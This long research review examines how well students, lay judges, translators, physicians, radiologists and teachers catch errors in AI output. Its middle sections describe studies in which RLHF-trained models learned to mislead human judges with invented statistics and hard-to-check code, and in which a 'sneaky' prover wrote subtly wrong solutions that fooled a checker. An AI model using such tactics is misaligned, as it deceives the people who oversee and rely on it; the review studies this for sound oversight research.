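|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | o1 |
| Errors in the answer | 11 | 3 |
| Students | 28 | 30 |
| Students who found errors | 21 found all or nearly all | 11 found all three, 5 found two, 7 found one, 7 found none |
| Students who fully corrected the answer | 10 | 8 |

Some of GPT-4's errors were easy to see. It once gave 4,167 ohms as the result of a calculation that comes to about 4.17. It also contradicted itself by assuming a value that followed directly from the numbers in the question.

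o1's main error is of another kind, and seeing it requires some idea of the problem. *Reactive power* flows back and forth between a source and a device without doing useful work. If a source supplies useful power P and reactive power Q, its *power factor* is P/√(P² + Q²), which is 1 when Q is zero and falls as Q grows in either direction. In the problem, P is always 50 watts, but the load's reactive demand varies between −36 and +60 units (volt-amperes reactive). A permanently connected inductor adds a fixed amount to this demand. A capacitor subtracts a fixed amount, but only while a switch connects it. The task is to choose the two amounts and a rule for the switch so that the worst power factor over the whole range is as close to 1 as possible.

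o1 chose amounts that bring the total to exactly zero at both ends of the range:

- With the capacitor off, the inductor adds 36, so a demand of −36 becomes 0.
- With the capacitor on, it subtracts 96, so a demand of +60 becomes 60 + 36 − 96 = 0.

This arithmetic is correct, and o1 introduced the plan as "a common approach". But at a demand of 12, the middle of the range, the total is +48 with the capacitor off and −48 with it on, so the power factor is only 0.72. The best design puts the two zeros a quarter of the way in from each end, at −12 and +36. The total then stays within 24 of zero, and the worst power factor is 0.90.

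Placing two bus stops on a straight road is the same problem. If the stops are at the ends, someone who lives in the middle has to walk half the length of the road. Moving each stop in from its end by a quarter of the road's length cuts the longest walk to a quarter of the road.

A student who checks o1's calculation of the two amounts line by line will find no errors. The mistake is in the plan, which a person might also think of. Talkington and Molzahn mention a student who solved the problem before looking at o1's answer, got the same wrong result and then did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is normally a good way to check an answer, but it doesn't help if the judge and the model make the same mistake.

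In one of the other two errors, o1 wrote that the total could reach 60 or 96 at the extremes, although its own design keeps it within 48. In the other, it wrote that nobody could do better with "a single fixed capacitor". Talkington and Molzahn object that the capacitor is switched, not fixed, but the problem itself describes the capacitor's value as fixed, so o1's wording is defensible. The claim is still false, because a better design exists. A student who had found that design might have seen no need to list the claim as a separate error, and would then have scored two out of three.

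The drop from 21 of 28 students in 2023 to 11 of 30 in 2025 may overstate how much harder o1's answer was to judge, because the two counts use different standards. If two out of three counts as "nearly all", 16 of the 30 students (53%) succeeded in 2025, compared with 75% in 2023. With classes this small, that difference could be chance.

The number of errors should have had the opposite effect, because finding nearly all of eleven errors should be harder than finding nearly all of three. In 2025 the students together found 50 of a possible 90 errors, or 56%. If GPT-4's errors had been equally hard to spot, and finding one had not affected a student's chance of finding another, only about 2% of students would have found ten or more. Some students are better at finding errors than others, so the figure would be higher than 2%, but it would hardly reach 75%. GPT-4's errors were therefore probably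 easier to spot individually than o1's.

The classes don't seem to have differed much in ability. Ten of the 28 students fully corrected GPT-4's answer and eight of the 30 fully corrected o1's, a difference well within chance, though they were working on different circuits. (Talkington and Molzahn conclude that more students found no errors in 2025 than solved the whole problem, but their own tables show seven and eight.)

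The students, the circuit and the number of errors changed along with the model, while the course, the type of problem and the instructions stayed the same. More importantly, these figures rest on one answer from each model, so the study compares those two answers more than the models themselves. Another attempt by o1 might have contained an obvious blunder, or no error at all. The students also knew that the answer was flawed and saw no correct ones, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate. Experienced power engineers might have recognised the bad plan immediately.

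OpenAI released o3 as the 2025 course was ending. It answered both years' power factor problems essentially correctly, but still struggled with a problem about network power flow equations. If Talkington and Molzahn had run a third round with o3 and the same two power factor problems, the students would have had almost no errors to find.

### Members of the public checking answers of varying difficulty

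In a much larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave the same questions to 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The models came out between 2020 and 2023, and the newest included two versions of GPT-4. The questions covered additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, the sizes and locations of cities, science from basic to graduate level, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. Each question had a difficulty score between 0 and 100, an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it. The study is easy to mistake for evidence that people miss a growing share of model errors.

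In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge some of the answers. Most were not experts. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or *avoidant*, meaning that the model had not really answered, or they chose "unsure".

Participants often accepted wrong answers. The problem was small only for easy additions and for a fairly wide range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. Participants could recognise which questions were hard but did not reject answers to those questions more often, even though the models made more mistakes on them.

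According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*, participants typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for right ones. The actual miss rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that people accept, may be higher. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often, among answers that are not avoidant, people believe a wrong answer is correct. If that total includes the correct answers, the measure understates the miss rate. For example, if 50 of 100 answers are wrong and people accept 20 of those 50, the measure is 20% but the miss rate is 40%.

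Zhou and colleagues report people's verdicts by question difficulty, not by model, so the figures don't compare model generations. The main text also doesn't name the models whose answers people judged. The trend over time comes from the other part of the study, in which simple automatic rules, rather than people, scored about 4.2 million answers. Newer models were right more often, but they also stopped avoiding questions and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

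If models give more wrong answers, more will go unnoticed, even when people miss the same share as before. Zhou and colleagues are therefore right to worry about people relying on these answers, but their experiment gives no reason to think that the miss rate rose.

Much of the avoidance by the oldest models consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than statements that the model could not answer. Judges would have rejected such text easily, so these models were easier to supervise partly because their output was so bad.

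The study's main strength is that every model was given the same questions in the same 15 wordings. It would have been a proper comparison between model generations if a fixed group of judges had then seen answers from several of the models, with the results separated by model. Zhou and colleagues have published the answers and the human verdicts, so other researchers could still attempt that comparison if the records show which model wrote each answer and include enough verdicts per model.

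The models in the *Nature* article were already old when it appeared in September 2024, as several outside researchers pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). One also noted that the human participants were not experts. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried some of the study's example questions on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, however, collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models still showed the same weaknesses. Both sides were arguing about how often the models fail, and neither tested whether people notice the failures.

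### What happened in machine translation

Translation researchers faced a similar problem in 2018, when a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The raters had scored sentences one at a time, without the surrounding text.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones, some as isolated sentences and some as whole documents. When judging which translation better conveyed the meaning of the original, the translators had no clear preference for isolated sentences but preferred the human translations of whole documents. They found the human translations more fluent in both cases.

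The translation system and the type of judge were the same in both conditions, so the added context probably explains the different verdict. Once a system translates most sentences well, a larger share of its remaining mistakes are inconsistencies between sentences, such as translating a company's name in two different ways. Even a highly skilled judge can't notice this kind of mistake when shown only one of the sentences.

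Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, showed that the choice of judge matters too. Professional translators, with the full documents available, marked every error in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations by the best systems in the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Crowd workers, who are paid online raters and usually not specialists, had already scored these systems. The professionals ranked the systems very differently and clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowd workers did.

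Neither study measured how many errors the professionals themselves missed, because both took the professionals' verdicts as the standard.

WMT has since begun to show raters sentences in the context of the document, and in 2024 it adopted a procedure in which raters mark faulty passages before giving a score. It is still one of the longest-running series of human judgements of successive AI systems, but it ranks the systems and does not test the judges, and its texts change every year.

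The history of translation shows a drawback of keeping conditions constant from round to round. If WMT had stuck with crowd workers and isolated sentences, its results would have been easier to compare over time, but the test would have missed many of the remaining errors. A panel of physicians could also miss errors if it always sees treatment plans without the patient's full record. Older models might recommend doses that are wrong for anyone, while a newer one recommends a normal dose that is dangerous only with another drug the patient takes. The researchers would have to add the record to the test. As with new tools, using both formats for one round would show how much the format alone changes the miss rate.

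## Does training for human approval make errors harder to see?

If a newer model's errors are harder to spot, one possible reason is that developers train models to win people's approval, though comparisons of successive models don't show whether this is the cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict people's ratings. Training then adjusts the original model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

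An output can earn a high rating by being right or by seeming right. The share of outputs that judges approve is

(share correct) × (1 − false alarm rate) + (share flawed) × (miss rate)

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and judges have a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40%. They approve 60% of the outputs. Training could raise this to 70% in three ways:

| Change | Approved | Undetected errors per 100 outputs |
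|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 |
| Correct outputs rise from 50% to 75% | 70% | 10 |
| False alarm rate falls from 20% to 0% | 70% | 20 |
| Miss rate rises from 40% to 60% | 70% | 30 |

All three changes earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easiest for the model to learn. A model that can't work out the right answers can still learn to make its answers more convincing.

Training makes errors harder for people to see only if the model learns to exploit a weakness that people share with the reward model. Some tricks work only on the reward model. In one older experiment, a system trained to get high automatic scores for its summaries wrote barely readable ones, which any judge would have rejected.

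The miss rate can also rise because training removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so researchers have to compare the two versions of the model on questions that both get wrong.

### Judging the same model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs. Human judges assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

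In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could look at the passage, but few could have read all of it, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. A full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether each program was labeled correct.

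Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with the students' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two students' verdicts (0.63).

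They then sampled 250 questions for each task. The miss rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 of the 250.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts overall | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

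The models' correctness hardly changed. In the first reading experiment, the judges were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained.

Wen and colleagues don't list rates of false alarms, where a judge rejects correct output, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of how these changed. Each additional flawed output a judge accepts adds one to both approvals and wrong verdicts, while each additional correct output rejected adds a wrong verdict but removes an approval. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so the students must have rejected correct programs about as often as before. They had therefore become worse at telling correct programs from flawed ones, not just more willing to accept programs. In the first reading experiment, wrong verdicts rose much more than approvals, so the readers probably rejected more correct answers too.

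The judges seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. The readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most judges made more mistakes with the trained models (71% and 76% of the readers and 90% of the students), so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The programming result is the least statistically certain, with only ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

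The outputs suggest why the judges missed more errors. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The trained model defended one wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model sometimes switched from arguing for one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to notice.

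The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true labels and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase. The evidence for the reading task is weaker than it looks, because these models' arguments were often unconvincing and left readers unsure, and the study counted "unsure" as a rejection.

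### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in 2026 on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these results. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but when they reran the training, the reading model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they looked more closely at the code.

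They found that the software had cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the reading model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the reading model could hardly use the first of the three ways to raise approval.

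Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper doesn't mention these limits. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the reading model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of it, so readers could hardly have recognised the problem.

They then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages. They had to replace Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't take in texts of that length. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. This time, training raised correctness from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment correctness had stayed at about 50%.

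Several things had changed at once, so they also tested the new model and instructions without the text that had originally been missing. They define *reward hacking* as correctness falling while the reward rises, and this did not happen, although correctness stayed close to chance. They still conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. Their own result contradicts this, because the reward hacking should have returned when they removed the text again. Their definition is also too narrow for the question of human oversight, since a model that wins more approval while its correctness stays at chance is still gaining by seeming right.

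Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the corrected model's errors judges would miss. Judges could miss a larger share of the errors even if the model makes fewer. If that share rose from 46.7% before the corrected training to 70.2% afterwards, the same rates as in the original study, undetected errors would still fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 outputs.

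Wen and colleagues replied in a December 2025 version of the critique. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted or trained the language models to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. They also say popular training software commonly shortens texts, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say withholding the story from the reward model imitates a situation where people don't have time to check a long article.

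The reply is reasonable about intent but less convincing about realism. The human readers had only three minutes, but they had the passage, so the reward model was a poor stand-in for them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges also couldn't read the whole story, but those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Even if shortening texts is common, that doesn't make it normal to remove the information needed to answer nearly nine in ten questions.

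The critique does not undermine the measured miss rates, because people did accept more of the trained models' wrong outputs. But it does mean the reading results are no longer evidence that RLHF normally has this effect. They show what can happen when neither the model nor whoever rewards it has the information needed to find the right answer. A company could create a similar problem by training a medical model on ratings from physicians who never saw the patient's record.

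The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun this experiment. Its main weakness as a model of RLHF is that the reward came from two easy tests rather than from a model trained on human ratings. A program that passed those two tests earned no extra reward for passing the rest.

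### Rewarding correct answers alone

Training can also make errors harder to see when the reward doesn't depend on human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and at first rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

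In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each of a series of solutions from different stages of training was correct. The contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on, and made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions from each stage, so a change in the share of flawed solutions can't explain the decline. But these errors include false alarms as well as misses. Someone who can't follow a correct solution within 45 seconds may well reject it, so the miss rate didn't necessarily double.

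In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on correctness had a much smaller effect on judges. The order in which the models wrote their outputs may partly explain the difference. The reading model in the control gave its answer before its argument, so changing the argument could not improve the answer. Kirchner's model worked through the problem before answering. If a strange way of writing helped it reach correct answers, training would reinforce that style even if people could not follow it.

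Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions *legible*, meaning easy for someone else to check. They used a much smaller model as a checker and repeated these steps for several rounds:

1. Train the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the large model in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that convince it.
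3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data, so that the same tricks will not work again.

By the end of the training, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as solutions from before it. The model had also become better at maths, but OpenAI reports that it improved only half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid it by training one model only to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check.

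The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the model correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times nine is 36. In a later round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later mistake is harder to catch because all the arithmetic is right, so a judge has to compare the solution with the problem to find it. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

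In a more direct test of the mechanism, the large model earned rewards only for convincing the checker, whether or not its solution was correct. With the smaller checkers, it eventually got fewer than 20% of the answers right while still convincing the checker. This shows a model learning to seem right, though the checker was another AI model rather than a person.

The human contractors' accuracy, however, didn't change significantly over three rounds of this training. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' results, but it is weak evidence because it comes from the same flawed pilot. Kirchner and colleagues also retrained the checker between rounds on solutions whose correctness they knew, whereas Wen and colleagues kept their reward fixed. Regular retraining may have prevented the model from getting better at tricks that also fool people.

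Both studies used short time limits, and neither tested senior specialists. A developer could run a better test, because it has versions of its models from before and after training on human ratings. Experts in the field could judge both versions' wrong answers to the same questions, mixed with correct ones. Some experts would have a few minutes per answer, and others would have as long as they want. If experts miss more of the trained model's errors only under the short limit, those errors take longer to find, but experts can still find them. If the increase is just as large without a limit, more time will not solve the problem.

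## Physicians and teachers reviewing flawed AI output

Experts sometimes accept AI errors that they know enough to recognise. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias or anchoring. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whoever gave it. A physician who reads an AI diagnosis before forming an opinion may show both.

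Researchers who test judges should try to find out why the judges miss errors, because the remedies differ. A physician who can't recognise an error needs better information or a more specialised colleague, while one who could have recognised it but trusted the AI needs a reason to look again.

### Patient messages and diagnoses

Many primary care physicians now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians edit such drafts, some with planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes.

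This is a high miss rate on a task close to everyday work, but it doesn't show why the errors got through. Some physicians may not have known a statement was wrong, and others may have skimmed the draft or trusted it. Some may also have noticed a problem and left the text unchanged, as could the physicians who edited model answers in HealthBench.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and others, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that compared flawed advice with sound advice. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the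 researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

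These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the flawed advice in other cases didn't lower the second group's accuracy on those three, and all the cases were equally hard, the group's top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. Physicians who followed bad advice might have got some of those cases wrong anyway. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the planted errors were meant to be ones that trained doctors could identify. That makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but the physicians' unaided answers to the same cases would be better evidence.

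### Radiologists with wrong AI ratings

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine predates most medical use of language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

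| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. But when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore fail to notice how much its senior and junior radiologists differ at catching its mistakes.

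The figures probably overstate somewhat how much the AI influenced radiologists. They compare different mammograms, so they also depend on whether those with wrong suggestions were as easy to rate as the others. Radiologists also had to give the exact category to be counted as right, but one who chose a neighbouring category might still have sent the woman for the same tests.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers judged the same mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancer cases that the tool had missed, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. The readers had recognised many of these cancers six weeks earlier, so lack of knowledge can't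 explain the fall.

It is less clear that readers were simply following the tool. The study also included 14 cases in which the tool had marked something suspicious on a healthy breast, which should have led readers who followed it to raise more false alarms. Readers instead raised fewer, and the share of these cases that the median reader correctly passed as healthy rose from 21% to 39%.

The tool's scores may explain this. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured the readers. On one healthy mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and two did with it. But the readers always used the AI in the later round, and they may have become more reluctant to recall women for some other reason, which would also produce more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

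Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain why the readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found without the tool. Some readers may well have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

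### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a marking task whose right answer was hard to miss. Each teacher saw a student exercise in their own subject, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

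| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' background, subject and county, the AI label added 0.30 points to their error (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

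Both groups saw the same work and the same list, so the label effect reflects deference rather than knowledge. The effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark moved, on average, only about halfway from 5 to 8. Anchoring is an obvious explanation, but its size is unknown because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may also have thought that the wrong answer deserved a larger deduction.

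For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference (an estimated reduction of 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more when the mark was harsh. Under both labels, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient, perhaps because they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

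Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect on harsh marks, but they also found that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both conditions, though by less when the mark was harsh. They also asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, so the answers may partly be justifications for those marks.

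Nearly half of the teachers (48%) said they used AI tools at least once a week to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. The researchers did not compare the label's effect between these groups. The AI label added 0.49 points to the error of teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, but had no clear effect on those who rated their skills low. It also had a clear effect on teachers younger than 51 and on those with a master's degree or doctorate. Some of these subgroup differences could be chance, and confidence with technology is not the same as using AI, so it is unknown whether regular AI users defer more.

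The marks didn't affect any real student, and the median teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes. Teachers might check more carefully when a grade counts, or less carefully when they have a hundred exercises to mark.

### Telling deference from lack of knowledge

Researchers can rarely show judges the right answer, as they did with the teachers' list, but they can question the judges afterwards. After a physician has reviewed a set of treatment plans, the researchers take the flawed sentence from each plan the physician accepted, mix these sentences with correct ones, and ask the physician which are true. A physician who now rejects a flawed sentence knew enough to catch the error, and must have overlooked it or deferred to the AI.

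Suppose a physician accepts ten of 20 flawed plans but recognises seven of the ten errors when asked about them directly. The miss rate is 50%, but only 15% of the 20 errors were beyond the physician's knowledge. With the next model generation, the physician accepts 12 of 20 flawed plans and recognises four of the 12 errors when asked. The miss rate rises only to 60%, while the share of errors beyond the physician's knowledge rises to 40%. The direct question makes errors easier to notice, so these figures show what the physician could have caught under good conditions.

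Medical knowledge may not help doctors much in spotting AI errors that show up as a pattern across many patients. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which Aranzazu Viñas and others showed doctors an AI's classification of patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, yet the doctors did not notice that it was useless. The doctors' results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study.

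### When experts trust AI too little

Physicians can follow wrong AI advice without being biased. For example, an AI might be right in 90 of 100 cases, and a physician working alone in 75. If the physician always accepts the AI's answer, 90 cases are right, but the miss rate is 100% because the physician accepts all ten AI errors. If the physician always keeps their own answer, only 75 cases are right, but they avoid seven or eight of those ten errors, assuming the two make mistakes independently. The second approach handles flawed outputs better, even though it gets 15 more cases wrong overall.

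Several studies found physicians closer to the second position. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than they did. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

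The radiologists in that study also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both are based on the same shadow on the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of two separate tests. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees. So a specialist can give the AI too little weight on average and still accept its errors when the same thing misleads them both.

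A randomised trial in real consultations gave more reassuring results than the experiments with planted errors, though it doesn't show what physicians would do with a report that was wrong. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians had an AI-written report on the patient and others did not. A classifier could not tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the AI's content. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians ignored the reports, or if the reports mostly contained what the physicians would have written anyway.

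### What raises or lowers the miss rate

One defence against anchoring is to have experts answer before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether the order matters with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, and those working without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more.

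The trial contained no planted errors and the AI was usually right, so being drawn towards its answer mostly helped. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. Being drawn towards flawed advice could do harm, so the trial doesn't settle which order would lead to fewer missed errors.

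Answering first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI tended to repeat the answers that physicians pasted into the system. It did this even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard the physician's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. The AI is therefore more likely to give an independent second opinion if it has not seen the user's answer.

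Seniority helped the radiologists who received wrong ratings, probably in part because senior readers knew more. A junior reader who can't tell which category is right has little choice but to trust the suggestion. This result may not carry over to other work. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

The trial in Pakistan shows that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. She and her colleagues are developing a course to teach this to teachers.

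Warnings about particular cases look more promising. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, designed to show all 72 physicians errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT is on a benchmark and saw an accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

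The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments, so these physicians received both a reminder to be careful and evidence about which recommendations to doubt. The trial can't separate the effects of the two. The warning would also fail on any error that all three models missed, and a human check may matter most for those errors.

After the 2023 mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported these suggestions, but the experiment did not test them. The later mammography study is a reason for caution about showing probabilities, because its readers saw scores and still missed most of the cancers that the tool had missed.

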